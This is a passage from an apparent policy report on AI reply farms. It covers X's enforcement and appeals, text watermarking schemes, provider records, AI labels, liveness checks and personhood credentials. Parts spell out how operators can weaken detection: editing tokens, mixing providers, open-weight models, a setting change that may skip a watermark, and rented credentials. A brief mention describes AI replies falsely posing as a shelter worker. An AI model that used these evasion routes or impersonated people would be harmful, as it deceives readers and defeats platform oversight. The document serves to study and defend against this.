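The 12-hour bug can't have caused all of the complaints in March. One user said that X had locked an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months, so that suspension began well before the new filter went wrong. X didn't say how many accounts the bug affected. Reinstating 99% of them would leave 100 people without their accounts if the total was 10,000, or 10,000 people if it was a million.

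The April purge caught a different group, people who used secondary accounts privately, for example to bookmark posts or follow adult content. X suspended or deleted such accounts, according to Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, which summarizes a WIRED article. These accounts are easy to mistake for bots because someone who only reads posts can have much the same profile as the nearly silent fake followers in the TBTrackerX study.

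The most detailed public evidence on reversals comes from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people the right to challenge a platform's decisions. The country figures in X's *DSA Transparency Report* add up to about 79.9 million automated suspensions for manipulation and spam between April 1 and September 30. In the same six months, X received 236,825 complaints about suspensions of every kind and reversed the suspension in 59,054 cases, or 25%.

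The reversals are equivalent to only 0.07% of the spam suspensions, but they don't capture all of X's mistakes, because some people who lose an account don't complain and X rejects some complaints that it should accept. If one spam suspension in 200 was a mistake, X would have wrongly suspended about 400,000 accounts in six months, which is more than the total number of complaints it received.

The 25% means that the first decision was often wrong when someone challenged it. It doesn't mean that a quarter of all suspensions are wrong, because people who complain are much more likely than bot operators to have a good case. Other platforms have a similar record. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions of all kinds under the DSA, across all platforms, and won 30% of the time.

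X also decides complaints quickly. Its median response time was under an hour in every EU country except Lithuania, and about six minutes in Germany. This speed suggests that software handles most complaints as well. PiunikaWeb reported that users complaining online about the March suspensions also described almost instant rejections.

Some suspended users kept appealing. PiunikaWeb read Reddit threads in which several people said that X had restored their accounts after about five attempts, sometimes after telling them that restoration was impossible. Another person had sent 23 appeals and was still waiting. People who succeed are more likely to share their methods, so these threads don't reliably show how many attempts it usually takes. But if the same appeal can fail four times and then succeed, X probably didn't review it carefully the first four times.

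Suspensions are also difficult to review independently. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, reports that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs to judge the decision.

Platforms may be able to make fewer enforcement mistakes without letting through much more prohibited content. Meta reports in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by half after loosening its rules that January, while most kinds of prohibited content remained about as rare as before. This is Meta's own assessment, and rules on automation are only a small part of what it covers.

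### The platforms' own reply tools

Platforms have some reason to tolerate automated replies, because more replies mean more activity to show advertisers and more notifications to bring people back. They also sell or promote AI tools that write posts. X, for example, has a Grok button in its post box that suggests what to say. Social Media Today argues that this is essentially the same as the bots X is trying to remove, since in both cases a machine supplies words that readers expect to come from a person.

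Grok also replies under its own name. Between March and September 2025, X users made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, according to research described by the publication Indicator. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. That implies about 18 million interactions in total, so Grok is probably among the busiest reply accounts on X.

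Since July 2025, X has also let people use software to write Community Notes, the corrections that appear under misleading posts. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible to readers in the first three weeks of May 2026, the same month X was promising to protect human conversation from reply bots.

In July, X was also using Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from revenue sharing, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). When a user told Bier that many spammers were now producing replies with Grok, Bier answered that X had blocked the method the day before.

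Bier answers the charge of hypocrisy by saying that people come to X for "a pulse on humanity", and that X must resist whatever distorts it. Bier objects to software that engages with people "without a human in the loop", and to machine-written text that readers take for a person's own words. On this view, enforcement serves X's commercial interest, because a platform full of bots would eventually lose its human users.

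Grok's public replies can reasonably be defended because they largely meet the conditions that X sets for other bots. Grok answers people who have asked for it, and everyone can see that it is a machine. Readers may dislike the replies or find them wrong, but they don't mistake them for a stranger's opinion.

The defense is much weaker for Grok's writing suggestions. A person taps the screen, but readers see only that person's name and picture, and may well think the person wrote the words. X has good reasons to treat the writing button differently from a farm, since one person using it can't flood thousands of threads as a farm can. But the button still contributes to the experience Bier called unsettling, which is reading a machine's words when you expected a human's.

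Subscription fees are another possible conflict of interest for X, but they are probably not a strong reason for it to protect farms. Even if all 42,000 chatbot accounts had paid $8 a month, X would have lost about $4 million a year by removing them, which is small for a company of its size.

The larger problem is that X sells accounts a checkmark and a better place in the replies. According to eucrim, the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because anyone can buy the checkmark without a meaningful identity check, which gives a misleading impression of authenticity. X also exempts Enterprise customers from the API's reply limit, so a customer who pays enough can avoid the technical limit, though the rules against unsolicited replies still apply. X may have good reasons for this exemption, since a large company's customer service account is easier to hold responsible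 than an anonymous script.

X's purges are evidence in its favor, because each one lowers the activity and follower counts that a platform might be tempted to inflate. To show that it puts enforcement ahead of activity, X would need to publish how long automated accounts survive and how often it suspends people by mistake. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published their findings in January 2026, X's most recent enforcement report still covered 2024.

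## Watermarks, provider records and labels as checks on a reply's text

X has to infer which replies a machine wrote, but the company that runs the model could keep track of its output. The company can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that software can later recognize, or store a copy of everything the model writes. Unlike the detectors described earlier, these checks do not depend on machine-written text sounding different from human text.

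### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and their co-authors published the best-known early design in 2023. Companies now use other methods, but Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe one that is easier to follow and rests on the same idea. A model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then picks one at random, favoring those with high scores. The watermarking software changes this process slightly:

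1. It uses the previous token to set the starting point of a random number generator, so the same token always leads to the same random numbers.
2. With those numbers, it divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token as usual, but now picks green ones more often.

After "Barack", the word "Obama" is so much more likely than any other that the model writes it whether or not its list gets the bonus. The watermark therefore builds up only where several words are about equally likely.

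Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text, without access to the model, and count the green tokens. The test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens checked, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who knows nothing about the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds it.

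Kirchenbauer and colleagues classify a passage as watermarked if its z-score is above 4. One of their examples, a 36-token passage, had 28 green tokens when 9 would be expected by chance, which gives a z-score above 7. In a test with half the vocabulary on the green list, they detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages.

### False alarms and misses on short replies

Rearranging the formula gives the share of green tokens that a text needs to reach a z of 4:

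share needed = γ + 4 × √(γ(1 − γ) / T)

The table uses a γ of 0.25. The last column assumes that the watermark makes 40% of tokens green.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens needed | Chance of a false alarm | Watermarked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 40 | 21 (52.5%) | 17 in 100,000 | 7% |
| One longer text | 200 | 75 (37.5%) | 6 in 100,000 | 79% |
| 20 replies from one account | 800 | 249 (31%) | 5 in 100,000 | Nearly all |

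Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the chance of a false alarm at 3 in 100,000, but this figure assumes that the count of green tokens follows a bell curve. In text without a watermark, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) notes, the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The exact chance of 21 or more green tokens in a 40-token reply is about 17 in 100,000. If people write 100 million replies of this length a day, the test will wrongly flag about 17,000 of them, rather than the 3,000 expected under the bell curve.

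Even so, the false positive rate is very low, close to the 0.01% that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini on documents many times as long. The more serious problem is that the test would miss 93% of the watermarked replies.

That figure depends heavily on the assumed 40%. In the 36-token example, 78% of the tokens were green, and a watermark that strong would be easy to find in a single reply. But the example came from an old model with an open-ended prompt. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) write that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which leaves less room for a watermark. A short, conventional reply probably leaves even less room.

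### Pooling an account's replies

A platform can compensate for the small number of words in each reply by checking many replies from the same account together. In the table, 20 replies that individually provide almost no evidence are together almost certain proof that a watermarked model helped to write them. Pooling also reduces the number of tests. If the 100 million human replies came from 5 million accounts that each wrote 20, the platform would wrongly flag about 270 accounts a day.

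Repeated phrases complicate watermark detection. In the green-list design, the same pair of tokens always gets the same color, so a person who starts every reply with "Great point" could accumulate green tokens by accident. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. A platform would have to apply this rule across all of an account's replies, which would leave fewer tokens to check from a farm that repeats itself.

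An operator can also weaken the evidence by switching between providers. If half of the 20 replies came from a model with a different watermark, the share of green tokens would fall to 32.5%, but the test would still catch about 81% of such accounts. To evade the test reliably, an operator would need more than two models, or one without a watermark.

However, like the text detectors, pooling can't distinguish a farm from a person who uses a model for every reply. Someone who writes in Portuguese and has Claude, Anthropic's language model, translate each reply into English will post only watermarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) confirms that translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word.

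### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues introduced, replaces the bonus for green words with a knockout tournament. A version with three rounds works as follows:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to give every possible next token three random marks, each 0 or 1.
2. It draws eight candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times.
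3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first mark wins, and chance decides ties.
4. The four winners compete on their second marks and the last two on their third. The final winner becomes the next token.

Someone with the key can recalculate the marks and average them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, and watermarked text more. In the first round, if two candidates are different words, the winner has a mark of 1 three times out of four. If they are the same word, there is nothing to choose between and the chance stays at one half. The expected first mark is therefore

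0.5 + 0.25 × D

where D is the probability that two draws give different words. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". If each has a probability of one half, D is 0.5 and the expected mark is 0.625. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so D is close to 0 and the software learns nothing. Most of the researchers' experiments used 30 rounds, which provide more evidence per word, although later rounds add less than early ones.

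The tournament doesn't favor any word in the long run because the marks change with the context, which seems to protect the quality of the text. When Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses from its Gemini chatbot, users' approval rates differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant.

Editing can quickly damage the watermark. The marks for each token depend on the four tokens before it, so changing one token can also spoil the evidence from the next four. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that a token and the four before it all remain unchanged is 0.75^5, or about 24%.

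### Which companies watermark text in 2026

Google has watermarked Gemini's responses since 2024. Text that customers generate through its API, the usual route for a reply farm, also carries the watermark, according to a correction posted in a Google developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*

Anthropic began watermarking text in August 2026. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers its newer models worldwide, including through the API and other companies' cloud services. Text from several older models may not carry it reliably if the customer changes certain settings for how the model picks words. An operator who knows this can probably avoid the watermark with a one-line change.

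OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, has a much larger gap, because API customers have to opt in and a reply farm has no reason to. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were to get the watermark first for users in the European Union. Sharma (2026) wrote in early October, in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, that this rollout would take place over the following weeks.

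OpenAI's watermark test catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, according to figures published by the company and reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. If the evidence grows with the square root of length, as in the rough model of Fast-DetectGPT, the same test would catch about 18% of 40-token replies. Pooling 20 replies from each account would then catch nearly every account. If the operator's software changed a quarter of the words in each reply, pooling 20 replies would still catch about two thirds of accounts.

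A false positive rate of 1% is too high for a whole platform, though, because it would produce a million false alarms among 100 million human replies. If the rate were limited to 3 in 100,000, the detection rate for a single 200-token passage would fall from 80% to about 20% in the rough model, but pooling 20 unedited replies per account would still catch about 99% of accounts. Pooling therefore seems to be the only way to make watermarks useful for replies.

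Watermarking won't help if providers leave short texts unmarked. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European code of practice that prompted much of the work on watermarking requires watermarks only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Most replies are much shorter. Anthropic says it watermarks all text from supported models but warns that a very short passage may not contain a reliable signal.

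Platforms also need access to the detectors. Each provider has its own key, so X would have to run a reply through several companies' tests. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for some businesses that need to check their own output. Anthropic does not list social media platforms among its examples. OpenAI is giving researchers access first, and in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* it describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, suggests a central service that would pass a text to every participating provider and return the results.

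### Records kept by the provider

A provider could also store everything its model writes and let outsiders check whether a text matches any of it. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) tested this idea. The paper's software compares the submitted text with every stored output, by shared words or by meaning, and reports a match if the most similar output scores above a threshold.

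Paraphrasing weakens a search of the provider's records much less than it weakens a watermark. In one test, a language model wrote 300-token answers and a second model reworded them heavily. Detection using a green-list watermark fell from 100% of the original answers to 51% of the reworded ones, while a search of the records for shared words found 97% of the reworded answers. Both methods had a false positive rate of 1%.

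Short texts are also hard to match. When the researchers searched with only the first 20 words of a reworded passage, they found fewer than a quarter of the matches. Detection improved quickly with length and leveled off at about 50 words. A farm that posts the model's words unchanged is easier to catch, since the stored copy will be identical. But a match on a reply like "Congratulations on the launch!" is weak evidence, because plenty of people will have written the same thing without a model.

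False matches also become more common as the collection grows. If each stored output has a probability ε of resembling an unrelated human reply, the chance of at least one false match among N outputs is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

With an ε of one in a billion, the chance of a false match is about 1.5% for 15 million outputs, the size of the researchers' largest collection, but 63% for a billion. A provider could reduce this chance by searching only outputs from the hour before the reply appeared. If it stored a billion outputs over a year, an average hour would contain about 114,000, and the chance of a false match would be about 0.01%. Operators could respond by waiting longer before posting, but they would lose the advantage of being among the first to reply.

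If a provider recorded which customer requested each output, it could tell that 200 apparently unrelated accounts were posting text requested by the same customer. A watermark can't show this connection, which would be more useful for finding reply farms than knowing that a model wrote the text.

It would also be more invasive. The provider would have to keep private conversations that it might otherwise delete, even though the great majority of its customers have nothing to do with reply farms. Anyone allowed to use the matching service could also test guesses about what other people had asked a model to write. For example, an employer could submit a sentence from an anonymous complaint and learn that a model had helped to draft it. Anthropic says its watermark, by contrast, contains nothing that identifies a user, organization or conversation.

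Storage is cheap. The researchers estimated in 2023 that all of ChatGPT's output would take about 5 terabytes a month. But the law firm Freshfields says the European code makes record-keeping optional, and another firm, PLMJ, notes that record-keeping alone isn't sufficient under the code.

### Signed metadata and open-weight models

A provider can attach signed metadata to images and documents. This is a note in the file that records where the content came from, signed with the provider's secret cryptographic key so that nobody can forge or alter it without detection. Puccetti considers such metadata fully reliable where it is present.

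A signed note doesn't work for replies because it is attached to the file rather than the words. When someone copies a sentence from a chatbot and pastes it into X, only the characters are copied. Software that posts through an API also sends just a string of characters. Even images often lose their metadata when they are uploaded, screenshotted or converted to another format, as OpenAI acknowledges. A platform could add a separate field for a signed note alongside each reply, but the operator would have to submit the note, and a reply farm would leave the field empty.

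An operator who runs an open-weight model can avoid all three checks. SynthID-Text and the green-list watermark both work in the software that picks each word, which the operator can replace with a version that adds no watermark. No provider sees the output, so nobody else has a record of it or can attach a signature. The political network that Linvill and Warren studied was already using Dolphin, an open-weight model, in 2024.

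Watermarks and provider records may still catch operators as careless as the one behind fox8, since some farms will probably keep using whichever commercial model is convenient. But a missing watermark never proves that a person wrote a reply, and platforms would tend to catch the least sophisticated farms first.

### What a label would achieve

The best evidence on how readers would react if a platform knew that a model had written a reply and told them comes from *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy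 from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points, and the labels made no significant difference. They also did not change how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. Disbelief can't explain this, because 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it. The 2025 preprint by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gives the separate comparisons:

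| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |

The first row is closer to conditions on a platform, where human replies have no label. The interval is consistent with an AI label reducing persuasion by at most 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the message's effect. Older participants reacted about 3 points more negatively to AI labels than to human ones.

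Labels could do more in a reply section than this experiment suggests. Its messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can judge without knowing the author. One reply in the Zurich experiment claimed to come from a worker at a domestic violence shelter. An AI label would be much more damaging to a reply like that, because it would expose the claim as false. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more human. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) do report that labels made content seem less accurate, but with limited broader effects.

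People seem to understand a clear label. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, influencers can let an AI agent use their accounts to answer comments, and each of its replies has an "AI Agent" tag beside the account's name. Researchers showed 300 survey respondents an example, and 83% correctly said that AI had written the reply with little or no involvement from the influencer. The researchers asked directly about the tag, though, so people scrolling past it might notice it less often.

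Neither study tested whether a label stops readers from counting a reply as one person's opinion. Gallegos and colleagues measured how far one message changed people's own opinions, and the Weibo survey asked respondents to say who wrote a single reply. A reader could correctly attribute ten replies to AI and still think the opinion was popular. A label could also remove the false impression of a crowd without making each argument less persuasive, which would be a considerable success against synthetic consensus.

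Researchers could test whether AI labels stop comments from changing how much support readers perceive by adapting the experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues, in which ten agreeing or disagreeing comments shifted perceived support by 16 points. Some participants would see the same ten comments with AI labels. If they ignored labeled comments when estimating support, the 16-point gap would disappear. A third group should see labels on only some of the machine-written comments, since no platform will find them all.

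Partial labeling might even help the farms that escape it. In the earlier parking charge example, ten independent supportive replies raised a reader's confidence that the charge was popular from 20% to 94%. If a farm wrote all ten and the platform labeled five, a reader who ignored the labeled replies and trusted the rest would still be about 65% confident. Readers who had been suspicious of the whole thread might also take the missing labels as a sign that people wrote the other five.

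Labels based on watermarks would create the opposite problem for people who write with a model's help. If all of the Portuguese speaker's translated replies carried an AI label, readers might disregard them even though they express a real person's opinion.

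## Proving that an account belongs to a person or a declared agent

To stop reply farms without penalizing people who translate or polish their replies with a model, a platform can check accounts instead of texts. This also requires fewer checks, since an account that posts 5,000 replies may need only one. Better language models make generated text harder to recognize, but they don't increase the number of people available to pass a camera check.

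Checking an account doesn't show who wrote its replies, though. A verified person can paste in a model's replies or hand the account to software after the check. In the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview, a researcher approved every reply before it went out, and any member of the team could have passed a camera test for the account that posed as a trauma counselor.

### X's liveness checks

X introduced its own "quick liveness check" in October 2026, which it may ask for if its systems flag an account for "unusual or automated-looking activity", according to an announcement that MediaPost quotes. The user can submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. Hutchinson reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026) that X will soon let people wave a hand in front of the camera instead, which could be less intrusive.

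*Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines liveness detection as a set of techniques for deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor rather than, say, to a photograph. These techniques can accept a fake or reject a real person, and outsiders would need the rates of both errors to judge how well X's check works.

X's options provide different kinds of evidence. With Face ID, the phone compares the face with one it has stored and sends the app only the result. X learns very little about the person, but someone could use the same phone to verify many accounts unless X limits how often it can be used. Google has such a limit for its own account checks. A selfie video could show X that the same face is behind 50 accounts, but only if X keeps a record to compare it with. A waving hand is probably the weakest evidence, since a hand is harder than a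 face to match to a person.

How long a company keeps a liveness video therefore matters for both privacy and catching farms. Tom's Guide's *Age verification on X* reports that, for X's separate identity checks, the contractor Persona deletes ID images and selfies after 30 days, while Stripe keeps its data for as long as the user remains a creator. These periods may not apply to liveness videos.

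Someone who refuses to prove they are human can lose access to their account, as one blogger did. In *𝕏 に人間と認められなかったので活動を停止します* ("X didn't recognize me as human, so I'm stopping"), Spiegel (2026) describes losing an X login because of a Firefox feature that keeps websites separate. When Spiegel tried to sign in again, X asked for proof of humanity and said to continue in its phone app, which Spiegel had never installed. Spiegel tried the app on an Android tablet but gave up when it required biometrics. Without signing in, Spiegel could still read other people's posts but couldn't close the account.

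This is a single case, and Spiegel chose not to finish the check. But when an account leaves a check unfinished, X can't easily tell whether it belongs to a bot that was unable to complete it or a person who refused.

### Reddit and other services

According to PPC Land (2026), Reddit announced similar checks on March 25, 2026, in a post by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Reddit intends to ask accounts to verify only in "rare" cases where they seem "fishy", and may restrict those that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. One possible trigger is unusually fast posting. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts and labels legitimate* (2026) reports that Reddit already removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, so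 the checks supplement a much larger system.

Reddit accepts Face ID and passkeys as evidence that an account belongs to a person. A passkey is a cryptographic key on a phone, computer or small USB device, which the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or code. It is good evidence that someone has a device, but weaker evidence that each account belongs to a different person. An engagement farm with many phones could probably pass the check.

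Huffman says Reddit wants to know that a human is behind an account without learning who they are. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) also notes that AI-written comments don't break Reddit's sitewide policies. Reddit therefore checks whether a human operates an account and lets communities such as r/changemyview decide whether a model may write the replies.

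In October, Reddit said it planned to require a login even to browse, partly to curb scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Someone locked out of Reddit, like Spiegel, would then be unable to read posts as well as reply to them.

Google asks some users for a selfie video to confirm that bots didn't create or use an account for abuse such as spamming, according to its *Take, manage & use a selfie video*. Users need a phone or tablet with a camera to record it. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* says that users who fail twice must wait 30 days, which is a long time for a real person to go without a service.

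Truliv, a small social network, checks everyone once, when they create an account. Users blink and turn their heads on camera, and the company then discards the video and stores only the result. This is better for privacy, but a company that keeps no record of faces can't notice when one person opens 100 accounts.

### Personhood credentials

One member of the Zurich team could have passed a liveness check for all 34 of its accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prevent this without collecting names. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one digital credential. The holder can use it on many sites, with a different pseudonym on each, and neither the sites nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

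Designs vary, but a typical one could work as follows:

1. A person proves to an issuer that they exist, for example by appearing in person or presenting a physical document. The issuer records that this person has had their credential.
2. The person's phone creates a long secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to calculate a pseudonym. The same secret always produces the same pseudonym on that site, and an unrelated one elsewhere.
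4. The phone sends the site the pseudonym and a proof that it comes from a certified secret. If the pseudonym is new, the site opens an account.
5. If the site later bans the account, it can refuse that pseudonym forever.

An issuer can certify a number it can't see with a blind signature, a technique from the 1980s. In a toy version, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a number, it raises the number to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder.

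Suppose the phone's secret is 9. The phone picks a random number, 2, to disguise it, and calculates 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 33. The issuer sees only the 6 and signs it, which gives 30. The phone divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 15, the issuer's signature on 9. Anyone can check this with the published numbers, 3 and 33, because 15³ is 3,375, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 33. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the issuer's secret by trial and error.

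A blind signature isn't enough, because two sites that both received the signed number could match it. Adler and colleagues therefore rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to prove to a color-blind friend that two balls have different colors. Your friend hides the balls, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers would convince your friend, who still wouldn't know the color of either ball. Similarly, a phone can prove that it holds a signed secret number, and that its pseudonym comes from that number, without showing the number or the signature.

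Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, base the scheme on two limits of AI in 2024. It could not pass as a person offline or forge advanced cryptography. They trust selfies and live video calls much less, because AI can imitate both. The credential doesn't have to require biometrics. A government could offer one to everyone with a tax number, and the paper cites British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant existing project.

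### World ID

The best-known credential of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. People look into a spherical device called an Orb, which scans the iris and creates a credential based on its pattern. Fortune (2025) reported that they can also receive a cryptocurrency token for doing so.

About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Larger figures usually include people who have never had a scan. In February 2026, the trade publication Biometric Update reported nearly 40 million users of World's app but just over 17 million verified people. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported a similar gap in April 2025, with 26.1 million IDs and 12.35 million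 verified holders by World's count.

The verified total therefore grew quickly, by about 45% in a year, but it is still far too small for a platform to make World ID compulsory. If X has roughly 300 million monthly users, and every verified World ID holder were one of them, 94% of its users would still be unable to comply.

Regulators in many countries have objected to the project. Kenya banned it in August 2023, citing national security and privacy, according to ID Tech Wire. Spain ordered a three-month halt in March 2024, later extended to the end of the year, after complaints that included problems with withdrawing consent. Hong Kong also banned it, and Germany and Argentina opened investigations. In 2025 Biometric Update reported that Indonesia had blocked World's services. It also reported action in Chile over the collection of minors' biometrics. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy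 regulator ordered the company to stop, citing invalid consent and excessive data collection, according to the OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025).

Tools for Humanity replies that it stores no personal information or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the holder's phone. If that is true, a stolen database is much less of a worry, but the complaints about consent remain, because a person who needs the money may not feel free to refuse a scan that comes with a payment.

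Deleting all of a person's data also conflicts with limiting each person to one credential. An issuer has to keep some record, even if only an encrypted code, to recognize someone who comes back for a second credential. If it erased everything when people withdrew their consent, they could enroll again.

### Agents that identify themselves

Platforms can also ask honest operators to declare their software. The operator registers with the platform and supplies a public key. The software then signs each request to read or post with the matching private key, and the platform checks the signature. A valid signature shows which registered operator sent the request and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.

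The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025, one of its groups began adapting the method for bots under the name Web Bot Auth. Websites can use these signatures to identify software, but readers can't see them, so platforms still need to label automated accounts.

Developers can register permitted automated accounts with Reddit to receive an "[App]" label. The label has appeared on account profiles since March 31, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Before then, Reddit labeled only the content that apps posted. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* says the label is for so-called good bots. X has its own label requirement, and registering a bot with Reddit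 does not register it with X.

A signature can also show that a person approved an action. Okta and Vercel, two software companies, are working with World on tools to verify that a real human approved certain actions by an AI system. If applied to replies, these tools could distinguish AI-assisted replies from automated ones more directly than any text detector can. However, they would not show that the person had read the reply, and an operator could pay someone to approve replies in bulk.

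Schroeder and colleagues favor practical mechanisms over voluntary compliance. Reply farms won't declare themselves, and political sock puppets probably won't either, but declaration still helps with enforcement. Once useful bots can register easily, a platform can treat undeclared automation as a violation in itself, without having to show that the replies were spam. The platform also becomes less likely to suspend a helpful bot for looking automated.

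### Costs and objections

The checks for people differ in what they demand of users and of farms.

| Check | What another fake account requires | Who may be left out | What the platform can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face ID or passkey | Use of a device | People without a suitable device | That someone unlocked it |
| Selfie video | A few minutes of a person's time, or a convincing fake | People without a camera, or unwilling to show their face | The person's face |
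| Government ID | A genuine, stolen or forged document | People without documents | Usually a legal name |
| Personhood credential | Another person's credential | People whom no issuer accepts | A pseudonym for that site |

Truliv concedes that hired people can pass liveness checks for fake accounts, but argues that the checks still make mass automated account creation harder. The effect depends on the farm. If a hired person charged €1 per check, replacing the 42,000 accounts that X removed in July would cost about €42,500 instead of €550. That would seriously hurt a scammer who uses disposable accounts.

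A $1 check on each account would hardly affect the farm in the earlier profit example, which made 1.98 cents per reply from accounts that lasted 5,000 replies each. The check would add 0.02 cents to the cost of each reply. It would have to cost $99 per account to eliminate the profit.

Personhood credentials should be harder to obtain in bulk, but people can rent or sell them. If a platform allowed each credential 50 replies a day to strangers, the farm would need 20 credentials to keep posting 1,000 replies a day. It makes about $600 a month in profit, so it could pay up to $30 a month for each credential before losing money. Plenty of people would probably rent out a credential they hardly used for less than that.

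Defenders can answer that a banned pseudonym stays banned, so each seller can supply a given site only once. A platform can also repeat the check. The gaming platform FACEIT makes players it finds suspicious scan their faces again to confirm that they originally verified the accounts. FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ* lists the purchase of pre-verified profiles as one reason. But rechecking requires someone to keep data about the original face, which gives up some of the privacy that made the credential attractive. Comparing the faces on the holder's phone would protect more of that privacy, but the platform would have to trust the phone.

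Permanent bans also harm people whom the platform suspends by mistake. X reversed a quarter of the suspensions that people in the EU challenged in one six-month period. Someone whom X wrongly suspends today may be able to open a new account, even though the rules forbid it. They couldn't do that if each person had only one credential. A platform that adopts credentials therefore needs a much better appeals process than X seems to have.

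To avoid excluding people, Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers that rely on different evidence, such as government documents, biometrics or personal connections. This would also prevent a single company or government from deciding who may speak online. But a person might collect a credential from each issuer. If a site accepts five issuers that don't compare their records, a farm could open 200 accounts with 40 people instead of 200. Device checks involve a similar trade-off. Google lets people borrow a friend's or relative's phone for some checks, which helps people who don't have one but also makes the checks easier for a farm to pass.

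Adler and colleagues argue that the realistic alternative to credentials may be worse for anonymity, because if bots overwhelm the internet, institutions may demand systems that link everything people do online to their legal names. This is a strong argument for using a credential instead of a passport scan, but a weaker one for checking everyone. The cryptography also protects only the credential, so a platform still sees a user's IP address. Tests on Reddit comments by Desai and colleagues suggest that writing style can also link accounts.

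### A layered design for a large platform

Because each check has serious gaps, a large platform would do better to combine several and save the intrusive ones for accounts that already look suspicious. One reasonable design would work like this:

1. Declared agents register an operator, sign their requests, carry a visible label and reply only where someone has invited them. They don't need a face scan.
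2. New accounts can answer anyone who mentions or follows them, but can send only 20 replies a day to strangers. The limit rises as the account builds up a history or when its owner presents a personhood credential.
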